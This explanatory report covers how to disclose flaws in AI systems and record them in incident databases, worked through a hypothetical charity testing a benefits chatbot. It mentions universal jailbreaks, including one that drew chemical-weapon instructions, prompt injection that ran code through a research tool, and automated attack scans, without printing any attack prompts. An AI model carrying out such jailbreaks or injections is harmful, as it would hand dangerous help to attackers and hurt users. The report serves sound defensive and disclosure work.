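Transluce places a few severe safeguard weaknesses in this category, including universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safety rules across many kinds of harmful request. It treats most other problems with a model's conduct, such as sycophancy, manipulation and hate speech, as behavioural flaws.

Because of the condition about a fix, a dangerous flaw that nobody knows how to repair would not count as a security vulnerability, although it may be the kind that most needs secrecy. Transluce handles this case with a separate exception for dangerous information.

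The wrong refusals are a behavioural flaw. If a volunteer also notices that an oddly worded request makes the chatbot display part of another resident's conversation, that is a security vulnerability, and the charity should report it separately. That way, a dispute about the Spanish answers would not delay fixing the leak, and the charity could publish the Spanish results without revealing how to read other people's conversations.

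### What companies have agreed to receive

The charity next looks for a reporting channel that accepts each kind of flaw, but it may not find one. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 AI vendors from product lists compiled by the research company Gartner. They found that 36% had no disclosure policy, reporting channel or email address for security problems. Another 40% paid for valid reports, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 8% gave only a contact address. Only 18% of the vendors mentioned AI risks.

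Where policies did mention AI, their coverage varied greatly by type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Mentions as in scope | Mentions as out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

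Each percentage is a share of the policies' mentions of that flaw, not of all 264 vendors, and the numbers are small. Still, they suggest that the charity could easily report the exposed conversations but would struggle to report the wrong refusals.

Eight companies excluded AI flaws because they saw no demonstrable security impact, seven because they regarded the behaviour as expected, and five because they believed such problems could not be reproduced reliably. Google noted in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that it may not be feasible to prevent jailbreaks completely.

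Piao and colleagues compare AI companies to the maker of a spell-checker, whom nobody expects to stop it from correcting the grammar in an abusive letter. This is a reasonable defence of a company when the user has asked for the harmful text, but a poor one when a benefits chatbot gives false information to someone who asked an honest question.

The researchers also compared the policies with 320 incidents involving vendors in their sample, recorded up to December 2024. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the vendors accepted reports of such problems. Model theft and adversarial examples, to which Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave considerable attention, made up less than 10% of incidents.

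Part of this mismatch may come from the incident data. The researchers used the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on press reports, and journalists are more likely to hear about a racist chatbot than about a security hole that a company quietly fixed. Companies may also act on reports of flaws that their policies don't cover. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, fixed prompt-injection flaws although its policy didn't mention AI. Eight other vendors excluded AI flaws from their main programmes but gave another address for reporting them, without offering payment. The 5% figure is therefore a better measure of what companies have promised to consider than of what they will fix.

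The study covers policies up to August 2025, and a few have changed since. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a programme Anthropic opened for reporting jailbreaks that get its Claude Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. Anyone may report one without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They may also tell other affected companies, and they may publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic.

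Anthropic and OpenAI are stricter about jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must first get into a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Other developers may have no working channel for reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, says that even with personal contacts at these companies he has no guarantee they will act on a finding.

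If the vendor has no suitable channel for reports, the charity can write to the vendor's support address and to the county official who manages the contract. The charity should keep proof of delivery, because the disclosure window runs from the date of delivery.

### Finding everyone affected

The vendor may know at once which model its chatbot uses, but the charity probably doesn't. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on someone else's model either forward relevant reports or say which AI services they depend on. The charity asks the vendor for the model's name and version, and asks the county for the contract. It sends the first notice without waiting for either reply.

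Trying ten of the charity's Spanish situations on the AI company's own chatbot may help locate the fault. If the same errors appear there, the model is a likely cause. If they don't, the vendor's instructions or the state's Spanish guidance may be at fault, but this is only weak evidence because the same model can behave differently in different products.

The state agency matters because it can warn any benefits offices in other counties that bought the same chatbot. The charity might need weeks to find out which offices those are.

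Telling more people also creates more chances for a leak. OpenAI faced this problem after researchers, one group using its GPT-5.6 Sol model, found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of websites. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes the five-stage process that OpenAI then proposed:

1. The people who maintain the software confirm the flaw and test a fix, partly by having AI models look for ways round it.
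2. Organisations that need time to prepare, such as web hosts and makers of security filters, get early notice.
3. Government agencies join the response.
4. Once the fix and the plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the responders publish guidance and help people to install it.

OpenAI would decide which organisations hear about a flaw early based on their role in protecting others, how much time they need and whether they can keep a secret. The maintainers would make the final decision. Each recipient would get only the detail its job requires, such as signs of an attack to look for or a complete working exploit.

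A little arithmetic shows why OpenAI wants to limit early notice. If each recipient independently has a probability q of leaking the flaw during the window, the chance of at least one leak among n recipients is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 2%, the chance is about 10% with five recipients and 64% with fifty. The 2% is invented, and real recipients differ, but the risk grows quickly as the number of recipients rises.

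A leak about the wrong refusals would do little damage, so the charity tells all four organisations about them on the same day. It reports the exposed conversations only to the vendor and the county, which can bring in the AI company if the model turns out to be involved.

### FLARE-AI and the missing coordinator

People who find a flaw in several companies' products may have to report it separately to each. FLARE-AI, the open-source tool that Longpre and colleagues built, is meant to replace those separate reports with one. In their survey of 12 reporting systems, its designers identified five problems:

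- Researchers struggle to find the right channel and to learn how it works. For example, they can't always tell whether they may publish afterwards.
- Organisations accept different kinds of flaw and classify them in incompatible ways.
- The forms collect inconsistent information. One OpenAI form has 7 fields and the form run by MITRE, a non-profit that tracks attacks on AI, has 53. Most have no field for the exact version or for how the user reached the model.
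- Recipients seldom share reports in a form that other organisations' software can read.
- Few systems explain what to do about material that is illegal to possess.

Between June and August 2025 the designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, security coordinators and keepers of incident databases. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive the reports wanted a detailed one. As a compromise, the form has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and users see only the ones that apply. Researchers also pointed out that flattery by a chatbot might do little harm to one user but a lot across a population, so the form now has separate ratings for individual and social harm.

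The form has eight steps. In the first, the reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: has the flaw already caused harm, could someone exploit it maliciously, and does it involve child sexual abuse material? If the third answer is yes, the form stops the submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which fields follow. For the wrong refusals, the charity would answer yes, no and no, so its report would be classed as a real-world incident report.

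In step two of FLARE-AI, the reporter identifies the affected system and can add contact details. Later fields cover the harm, the evidence and any plans to publish. In step eight, the reporter downloads the finished report and chooses recipients from a list, with the likely ones already ticked by the software. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy by default, which makes it a less attractive target for thieves.

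The reporting system is only partly in use. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released it on 1 July as a demonstration that delivered reports to a few organisations that had agreed to take them (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). It also connects to VINCE, the system that the CERT Coordination Center uses to handle vulnerability reports, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Experts at the center can review a report, give the flaw a CVE number and notify several vendors. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still called the project early-stage and dependent on developers' willingness to take part.

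None of these accounts gives the number of reports received or flaws fixed, and Longpre and colleagues leave the tool's effect on reporting rates to future research. The charity can use FLARE-AI to write its report, but it should also send the report directly to the company, since ticking the company's name in the tool may not deliver it.

The tool carries out part of a larger plan for a Disclosure Coordination Center, which Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). As Longpre and Appel summarise it, the center would send each report to everyone in the supply chain who could act, from data suppliers to app makers. For sensitive flaws, it would also set how long to wait before publication and handle companies' requests for more time. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), the public would be able to see known flaws and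 what developers had done about them.

FLARE-AI supplies the standard report and some of the routing. It has no staff to judge how serious a flaw is, negotiate a deadline or ask a company that hasn't replied what it has done. The CERT Coordination Center does that work for security vulnerabilities, so an experienced coordinator could handle the exposed conversations. The wrong refusals fall outside the scope the survey recorded for CERT's form, so the charity will have to coordinate that response itself.

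A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology run a voluntary reporting programme. The office of Rep. Deborah Ross, who introduced the bill with two other representatives on 18 June, describes the programme as a way for developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their own models. That would be of limited use to a charity with a complaint about another organisation's chatbot.

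### Writing a report that someone will read

The charity's report will probably arrive among many others. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that software developers were struggling with a flood of vulnerability reports, some completely inaccurate. Participants in a July forum told the CVE Program (2026) that the volume was adding work at every stage, from checking reports to repairing flaws. In *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, Knight (2026) reports that Rumman Chowdhury expects AI reporting schemes to have the same trouble.

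A good report therefore lets a stranger confirm the problem quickly. Longpre and Appel recommend including a description, steps to reproduce the flaw, the policy it violates and a measure of how often it happens. The charity fits its report on two pages and attaches the evidence:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Benefits chatbot on the county website, free public account. The page shows no model name or version |
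| Dates | Tested 2 to 6 November 2026; notice sent 9 November |
| Type | Behavioural flaw that has already caused harm; no attacker needed |
| Summary | The chatbot tells eligible people that they do not qualify, more often in Spanish than in English |
| Frequency | Spanish: 18 of 60 conversations. English: 6 of 60. Gap: 20 percentage points (95% interval about 6 to 34) |
| Example | A cleaner with two children gives an income below the limit for food benefits. In Spanish, the chatbot tells her she earns too much. In English, with the same facts, it tells her to apply |
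| How to reproduce | Open a new account, switch off memory if possible, and enter the attached situations. Repeat each several times, because answers vary |
| Expected behaviour | Correct advice under the state's eligibility guidance, in either language |
| Harm | Families miss food, housing or childcare benefits. Caseworkers have met clients who never applied |
| Unknown | Whether the cause lies in the model, the vendor's instructions or the state's Spanish text |
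| Requests | Within three working days, stop the chatbot from ruling on eligibility in Spanish and show a telephone number instead. Then find the cause, and use the logs to contact people it wrongly refused |
| Recipients | The vendor, the county, the state agency and the AI company |
| Publication | 23 November 2026, unless all sides agree on another date |
| Contact | A named caseworker, with a telephone number |

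Two of the charity's entries would rarely appear in a report on an ordinary software bug. In one, the charity says what it doesn't know, so that none of the four organisations can dismiss the report by showing that the fault lies elsewhere. In the other, it asks for help for people the chatbot has already misled, because repairing the chatbot wouldn't help a family that gave up on food benefits in September.

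The list of recipients is itself useful, because the vendor has less reason to wait for someone else to act if it can see that the state agency has the same document.

### Setting the window

Transluce generally tells the affected developer about a security vulnerability first. If the product is publicly available, Transluce will generally publish within 60 days of that notice, though it may wait longer if both sides agree and the developer is trying in good faith to fix the problem. The 60-day limit is longer than the 45 days CERT announced in 2000 and shorter than the 90 days in the 2024 safe-harbour proposal. Little research supports any of these numbers. According to Zorz, OpenAI was still asking in October 2026 how long disclosure windows should be.

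For behavioural flaws, Transluce sets no standard period and may give no advance notice at all. It considers three things in each case:

- whether a specific fix exists, or the flaw is an unsolved scientific problem;
- whether the developer is likely to fix it during a reasonable window;
- whether secrecy would protect the public, or publication would help people choose a safer product without helping criminals.

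Transluce also lists five exceptions to its usual practice. It may withhold dangerous information, keep back some test material to check a repair, and remove personal data. A contract may restrict what it discloses, as in embedded assessments. It may also skip advance notice to developers that have retaliated against researchers or have no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour.

The last exception could apply very widely. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour terms in 67% of the 48 policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the other 120, which comes to about 54 of the 264 vendors, or one in five. The true share may be higher, because some vendors rely on terms that a bug-bounty platform supplies. Even so, if all testers used the exception whenever they could, most AI vendors would get no warning. Transluce says only that it "may" withhold notice, and it would be wise to do so rarely,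 because the vendor's customers would also miss out on an early repair.

The charity decides to wait 14 days before publishing its finding about the wrong refusals. The cause may still be unknown by then, but the vendor needs only hours to stop the chatbot from telling people in Spanish whether they are eligible. If it does, the charity will agree to wait up to 30 days for a proper repair, since the danger will mostly have passed. The charity will publish sooner if the county refuses both to change the chatbot and to warn residents, or if a journalist learns of the flaw.

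For the exposed conversations, it follows Transluce's 60-day limit and asks the vendor to switch off the affected feature immediately. OpenAI's plan suggests reconsidering such a limit if someone exploits the flaw, details leak, a published patch reveals it, or slow repair puts users at greater risk.

### The argument over early publication

Publishing early warns the people at risk. If 10,000 eligible Spanish speakers use the chatbot in a year and it wrongly refuses 30% of them, that is about eight people a day, or roughly 115 in 14 days, 490 in 60 days and 740 in 90 days. Given the 95% interval for the failure rate, the 14-day figure could be anywhere from about 77 to 165. It could fall outside that range if the charity's test situations were harder than typical ones.

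A public warning wouldn't reach everyone, and it might also help attackers. A rough way to compare the two effects is:

daily benefit of publishing now = (people harmed per day × share whom a warning would protect) − extra people harmed by attackers

If Spanish-language radio and local churches reached a quarter of the chatbot's users, a warning would protect about two people a day. It would give attackers nothing, so publishing seems better than waiting. Publishing seems worse for the flaw that exposes conversations, because few people are at risk while nobody knows the trick, residents can't protect conversations they have already had, and publication would tell thieves exactly what to type.

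The formula leaves out how publication affects the speed of repair. The evidence on this mostly favours disclosure. Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that disclosing vulnerabilities led software companies to release patches much faster. But those companies generally knew how to write a patch. A deadline may help less when a developer faces an unsolved research problem, or may push the developer to hastily add a filter that also blocks harmless questions.

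The charity has good reasons to give the vendor some notice even when no attacker is involved. The charity might be wrong, perhaps because the state changed an income limit the week before the test and the benefits lawyer missed it. The vendor could point that out in a day, whereas a public correction would also damage the credibility of the charity's next report. A frightening headline might also persuade people that applying is hopeless. If the charity gives the vendor two weeks' notice, it may be able to publish its warning with a working telephone number and instructions for applying again. Some legal safe harbours protect only testers who keep their findings confidential for an agreed time, so the charity checks the vendor's terms before it chooses a publication date.

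These reasons justify days or weeks of silence, but not letting the company decide when a researcher may publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic's bounty programme for weapons-related jailbreaks bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks, even resolved ones, without the company's consent. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. It is unclear whether a researcher who signs such an agreement may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Some researchers respond by posting their jailbreaks on social media, which the agreements were supposed to prevent.

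Companies can reasonably argue that fixing one jailbreak doesn't always stop close variants, so publication may still help attackers after a repair. That is a reason to keep the working prompts secret, but not to hide that the safeguards failed, how badly they failed or how long the repair took, which customers and governments have good reason to know.

Longpre told Stanford HAI that people usually report a flaw by emailing the developer privately or posting about it on social media, and that neither approach ensures anyone fixes it. A private notice with a fixed publication date combines the useful parts of both.

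### Deciding what to withhold

Withholding has a cost, because readers can't check evidence they can't see. The charity therefore withholds particular details for stated reasons, and decides separately for each audience:

| Audience | Wrong refusals | Exposed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The report and all 120 conversations | The exact request, the steps and the times |
| AI company | The same, with a note that the cause is unknown | Nothing, unless the vendor finds that the model is involved |
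| County | The same, plus a draft warning for residents | The kind of data exposed and the feature to switch off |
| State agency | The report and the vendor's name, so that it can check other counties | Nothing from the charity at first; the county decides when to bring it in |
| Public | The report and all 120 conversations, without personal details | Nothing before the repair or day 60, then a description without the exact request |

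The charity doesn't send anyone a copy of the other resident's conversation. The vendor can find it in its own logs from the time of the test.

For more dangerous findings, Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest keeping full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but letting researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or an agreed period has passed. Confidentiality agreements should also let researchers notify governments and other affected developers. A tester who got models to produce instructions for a chemical weapon could publish how many models failed, how reliably they failed, and when each developer was told, without revealing the jailbreak or the instructions.

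A description in general terms can still reveal too much. OpenAI warns that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability", and a skilled attacker may need only a hint about where to look. Testers can ask a specialist who hasn't seen the attack whether they can reconstruct it from the draft, and remove more detail if they can.

Some flaws never become safe to describe in detail, especially in models whose weights anyone can download. Transluce may withhold details indefinitely under its exception for dangerous information, which mentions such models. A tester can still publish that the flaw exists and how severe it is, so that a company choosing a model for its product knows to pick another or add protection.

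Testers may also hold back harmless material that they need to check a fix. The charity can publish its original 120 conversations because it will use new, unpublished situations to check the fix.

### Publishing

A few days before 23 November, the charity sends the final text to all four organisations. It asks them to correct factual errors and offers to print a short reply from each, but it doesn't ask for approval. If the vendor disputes the scoring of three conversations, the charity can show readers the result with and without those failures. If all three were Spanish conversations and no longer counted as failures, the Spanish rate would be 15 in 60, or 25%, still well above the English rate.

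The people the chatbot turned away need the report most, so the charity publishes it in Spanish as well as English and puts the practical advice first. The charity tells readers that the chatbot may have been wrong, explains how to apply, and gives them a person to call. The method and statistics come afterwards, with the dates of the test and the notice, each organisation's response, any change to the chatbot since the test, and a list of what the charity has withheld and why.

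By then the vendor may have fixed everything. The charity publishes anyway, because a resident who was wrongly refused in October won't learn of the mistake just because the chatbot now gives the right answer.

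## Recording flaws and incidents in public databases

By the end of November, the advice charity's findings are on its own website and in the files of four organisations. A benefits office in another state about to buy the same chatbot is unlikely to look in either place. If the charity also enters its findings in a public database, the office can find them by searching for benefits chatbots, even if it has never heard of the charity.

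Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database in late 2018 as a shared record of what had gone wrong with AI systems. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls that companies were repeating the same mistakes because nobody had built such a record. He contrasts this with aviation, which became safer partly by archiving and studying its accidents.

Rule-makers also need a record, because they can't tell from one complaint whether a problem is widespread. Piao and colleagues could compare vendors' disclosure policies with 320 incidents only because others had collected the incidents. A dated public entry makes it harder for a vendor to tell its next customer that nobody could have foreseen the failure.

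### Six collections

The main collections differ in what they count. The OECD, which keeps one of them, is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

| Collection | Keeper | One record describes | Source and editing | Size and state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | ARVA, a US charity | One occurrence of a failure, or a failure that recurs | CVE entries, automated scans and submissions; software drafts some reports | More than 470 reports for 2026 by mid-March; no new vulnerability records |
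| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative, a US charity | A harm or near harm, with the news reports about it | Press and public submissions; two named incident editors | Numbering past 1,800 in November 2026 |
| AIAAIC | An independent initiative | An incident or controversy | Press and public submissions | Open to reports on a 10-field form |
| AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | OECD | An incident or hazard under the OECD's definitions | News articles, which language models select and describe | About 19,500 incidents and hazards in early December 2026 |
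| MITRE ATLAS | MITRE, a US non-profit | A method of attack on AI, or a case study of one | Submissions from researchers and companies | Open to reports on a 53-field form |
| CVE | MITRE, with US government funding | One software vulnerability | Vendors and other authorised bodies write entries; NIST adds details to some | NIST added details to nearly 42,000 entries in 2025 |

A flaw recorded in a public database may not reach anyone who can fix it. Longpre and colleagues found in their survey that AVID, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC publish reports but don't coordinate with other organisations on the reporter's behalf. Of the five AI collections, only the AI Incident Database accepts anonymous reports, and only its form gives guidance on child sexual abuse material.

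The CVE list suits flaws like the one that exposed other residents' conversations, but it is a poor model for the wrong refusals. In *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026) explain that a flaw in code exists whether or not it has harmed anyone, so a catalogue can list it as a separate item. A biased hiring model does harm when an employer uses it to choose between applicants, so a record of the failure has to describe the use as well as the software.

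### AVID's 2026 rebuild

AVID originally covered any machine-learning system. In early 2026 ARVA rebuilt it around general-purpose AI, including the apps, agents and developer tools that companies build on large models. Majumdar writes in *What's New in AVID* that ARVA did this because many serious failures now arise in the whole system and not in the model alone. In one of his examples, an attacker could use prompt injection to run code through GPT Academic, a research tool. ARVA kept its pre-2025 records as legacy entries, noting that curators chose them under the older, broader scope.

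AVID's *Database* has two kinds of record. A report captures one occurrence of a failure, with evidence. A vulnerability captures a failure that recurs. If testers found that three vendors' chatbots wrongly refused Spanish speakers, each finding would be a report, and a vulnerability record could connect them. Reports come in four types, in order of increasing quantitative evidence:

- an *issue* rests on one sample or a handful;
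- an *advisory* is a qualitative judgement based on several incidents;
- a *measurement* has data and a metric;
- a *detection* is a measurement that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical.

For now, ARVA is adding only reports. Majumdar says that the field has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is, and that ARVA wants to work out a standard definition with others first. This caution means that a buyer who wants to know about recurring weaknesses has to read many separate reports and spot the pattern without help.

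Automation has increased the number of reports. The rebuild added 277, drawn from CVE entries for AI software, test results and failures that outsiders had submitted. Of the first 472 reports listed for 2026, 283 (60%) are results from Garak, a program that runs standard attacks on a model, and they cover five models. Each attack gets its own report, so one model from the Chinese company Moonshot, Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, accounts for 88 of them, all from 20 February. The titles name the model and the attack but don't show whether the attack worked. The number of reports doesn't show that this model is less safe than one with no entries, which perhaps nobody has scanned.

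ARVA also stopped expecting everyone to classify failures the same way. A security team can sort AVID's records by CVSS, a standard severity score, while a policy team applies its own categories to the same evidence. Another new tool drafts a report from a single web address, because early contributors disliked filling in the long form.

### NIST stops adding details to every CVE entry

The CVE list is much older and better funded than the AI databases, but its maintainers can't keep up either. A new entry may contain little more than a number and a short description. NIST has traditionally "enriched" each one in its National Vulnerability Database by adding a severity score and a list of affected products. Companies use these to decide whether they need to act.

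On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer try to enrich every entry in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year before. NIST had enriched 45% more entries in 2025 than in any earlier year but still fell further behind. Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, said "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

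NIST now gives priority to vulnerabilities that could have widespread effects, such as those in critical software. It still lists the others, but labels them "Lowest Priority" and does not schedule them for immediate work. It moved its backlog of entries from before 1 March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". NIST also no longer routinely adds its own severity score to an entry if the organisation that submitted it has already provided one. Users can email NIST to ask it to work on an entry.

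Flaws in small AI tools may well be among NIST's lowest priorities. AVID imports many CVE entries about such tools, so its users may find details missing there too. A group that reports a security flaw can help by including the affected versions and a severity score in its original submission, instead of relying on NIST to add them.

### Why a count is not a rate

The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to RockCyber. That is a rise of 55%, but it doesn't show that AI became 55% more harmful. The number of records depends on several things:

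recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share that someone reports × share that editors find and accept

If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, and reporting and editing stayed the same, a 55% rise in recorded incidents would mean that recorded incidents per use fell by about 22% (1.55 / 2 ≈ 0.78). Aviation authorities can divide accidents by flights or flying hours, but the people who maintain AI incident databases can't calculate a comparable rate because companies don't publish how often people use each product for each purpose.

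Counts for past years change as editors work through old material. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that, for this reason, its figures may not match the database's latest ones.

**Press coverage and language.** The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and at least 15 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Daniel Atherton, the database's lead editor, explains in *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) that he noticed reports of AI-manipulated media around Kosovo's election, then read more of the local press and worked backwards. His search supplied 14 of the 25 political incidents in that batch. He warns that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurs. The search recorded local cases that the international press had mostly ignored. It also suggests that many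 cases may be missing from countries whose local press the database's editors have not yet read.

**Unequal incidents.** The AI Incident Database's total counts each incident once, regardless of severity. It includes both a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people and a delivery robot that hit a bus shelter in Chicago.

**Duplicates.** The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* that the monitor is likely to treat later articles as a separate event. Trials and inquiries often make news months after the harm, so one harm could produce several records.

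**Changing definitions.** *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, there was no consensus on what an AI incident is. The OECD changed its classification method in November 2024 and then began reprocessing its older records. AVID has also changed its scope. McGregor says his team still constantly refines its criteria after eight years.

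These differences help explain why the OECD lists more than ten times as many records as the AI Incident Database, although both cover the whole world. Part of the gap exists because the OECD includes hazards in its total.

The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This is more informative than a raw count, but the amount of AI news is a poor measure of how much AI is used. If companies announced twice as many products next year, the share would fall even if nobody were any safer. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and describes changes in each theme's share of coverage, not how common each harm is.

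### The OECD's record of 27 July 2026

The OECD's monitor can publish a record about an article without anyone at the OECD reading it. A commercial service collects more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The software then classifies the individual articles and gives the event the most common label. Another model uses up to three articles to write the title, the summary and details such as the type of harm.

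Under the OECD's definition, an incident has led to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment.

On 27 July 2026 the monitor filed a news story about a general rise in software vulnerabilities as an incident. The summary in the OECD's *AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerabilities Leads to Cybersecurity Breaches in 2026* states that AI had doubled the discovery of vulnerabilities compared with 2025, and that this helped hackers, including autonomous AI agents, break into organisations such as Hugging Face. The model's explanation for the classification is that the article described real breaches, not just a risk of them.

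That label is partly justified, because the OECD's definition covers a "series of events" as well as a single one, and the breaches did cause harm. But the record has no particular victim, place or date, and it combines two different developments. When defenders find twice as many flaws, they can repair more of them, so part of the increase may have made people safer. The break-in at Hugging Face is itself an incident, so anyone who adds this record to one about that break-in will count the same harm twice. Recording the article as background, with links to the separate breaches, would have been more useful.

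Other entries are doubtful too. The OECD's monitor labelled a story about an AI model replacing most of a company's software developers as an incident, although its own explanation describes the information as "unverified and anonymous". On 1 December it listed a warning that advanced AI could cause asset prices to collapse.

The OECD discloses these limits. It labels machine-written text and says that it doesn't guarantee the accuracy of the articles and that the records don't represent its official views. The monitor is good for finding news stories quickly. A researcher who wants to count harms should first check a random sample of its records by hand.

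### Recording the benefits chatbot

The charity told the vendor that the chatbot had already caused harm, because caseworkers had met clients who never applied. Because none of those clients had saved a conversation, the charity can't yet document what happened to any of them. It can prove how often the chatbot failed in a test, so it starts by recording the test.

A week after publication, a resident brings in a conversation she saved on 8 October. The chatbot told her in Spanish that she earned too much for food benefits. A benefits lawyer confirms that she qualified, and she has gone without them for almost two months.

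| Database | After the test | After the resident comes forward |
|---|---|---|
| AVID | A measurement: wrong refusals in 18 of 60 Spanish conversations and 6 of 60 English ones, with the evidence attached | The measurement stays. The charity adds an issue report about the saved conversation and refers to the measurement |
| AI Incident Database | A submission with the charity's report. Editors may decline to call it an incident, because no document shows harm to a particular person | An incident dated 8 October, with the county as deployer, the vendor as developer and the resident as the person harmed. The test becomes supporting evidence |
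| OECD monitor | Nothing, unless the press covers the test. If it does, probably a hazard | Probably an incident, if news outlets report the case and the software accepts lost benefits as a listed harm |

The charity could argue for the label "detection" in AVID, since the gap between the languages is statistically significant. But it never set a threshold for a critical gap, so "measurement" is safer. The two databases also define "issue" differently. The AI Incident Database uses it for a harm that has not yet occurred or become known, while AVID uses it for a report with only a few samples.

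The charity submits its own entries to the AI Incident Database and AVID. The OECD has been developing a way for people to submit incidents, but its monitor has relied on press reports. If a local Spanish-language newspaper runs the resident's story on 1 December and a national paper follows on 10 December, the monitor might miss the first article and record the second, or it might count one refusal as two incidents. In the AI Incident Database, the same complaint from forty more residents might add evidence to the existing entry without changing the total number of incidents.

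Before it submits anything, the charity asks the resident for permission and removes her name, her exact income and the ages of her children. It also warns her that other people can copy a public record, so she may not be able to withdraw it later. When the vendor repairs the chatbot, the charity sends each database the date of the repair and the results of its new test, so that a county searching two years later will find the repair as well as the failure.

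The charity keeps the exposed conversations out of all three databases until it publishes its limited description of that flaw. It can then send the description to AVID.

### Who uses the records

McGregor lists labour activists and management consultants among the users of the AI Incident Database. The *Guardian* used its analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached an "industrial scale", and the OECD based its reporting framework partly on the database's work. That framework led European and international standards bodies to start work on standards for AI incidents.

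Researchers use the records as data. Human annotators could classify only part of the collection. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that by 2024 they had applied one detailed scheme for harms to 214 incidents. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a faster approach, in which language models classify the records under five schemes. Because nobody checks every result, the tracker's team compared the classifications of eight models with those of two expert reviewers.

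Companies can also search for failures of systems like the ones they plan to use. Kornilova and colleagues describe a method for this developed by Trustible, which sells AI governance software. Searching by model name works badly because a popular model will appear in many irrelevant incidents, and a different model may have failed at exactly the task the company has in mind. Trustible therefore has a language model write a short statement of each failed system's purpose, as its owner might have written it before launch. Trustible then compares these statements with the purposes in a client's inventory of AI systems.

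A county planning a benefits chatbot could find the charity's entry this way even if its chatbot used another company's model. But a search that finds no match proves little, because the database mostly contains events that journalists or academics noticed. The language model may also describe a system's purpose incorrectly.

These cases show that people consult the records and build on them. It is much harder to find evidence that a company changed a product and avoided a repeat failure, partly because prevented failures leave no record.

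### Who pays

In January 2026, McGregor appealed for money to support the AI Incident Database (*Funding the AIID*, 2026). The database had more than 5,000 reports attached to its incidents and over 400,000 active users in 2025, but it had always run on a tight budget. In November 2025, users transferred enough data to download the whole collection nearly 80,000 times. In December, traffic exceeded what the servers could handle free of charge.

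Staff are scarce too. The AI Incident Database's *About* page lists two incident editors and credits Atherton with 902 new incidents, compared with 93 for the next named contributor. If Atherton left, the project could lose much of its expertise in applying the database's criteria. The Digital Safety Research Institute, part of UL Research Institutes, supplies engineers and other support.

McGregor doubts that charitable grants suit routine maintenance, so he wants long-term sponsorship from companies that sell help with governance, risk and compliance. Trustible leads a one-year trial. Sponsors get early access to data and "direct input into the development of the database". This creates a conflict of interest, because a company that sells protection against AI failures may gain if the database makes some failures look common. The database's operators refuse paid blog articles, which reduces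 the conflict. They could also publish what each sponsor pays and asks for, and keep sponsors out of decisions about individual incidents.

Other keepers depend on different sources. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supports the OECD's monitor, and the US government pays MITRE to run CVE.

### Should there be an official register?

Volunteers can record only what somebody makes public. A government could require companies to report failures that never reach the press, along with the usage figures needed to calculate failure rates. McGregor argues in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that companies have a reason to want this, because without good official statistics the public will blame even the most responsible company for harm caused by the least responsible one.

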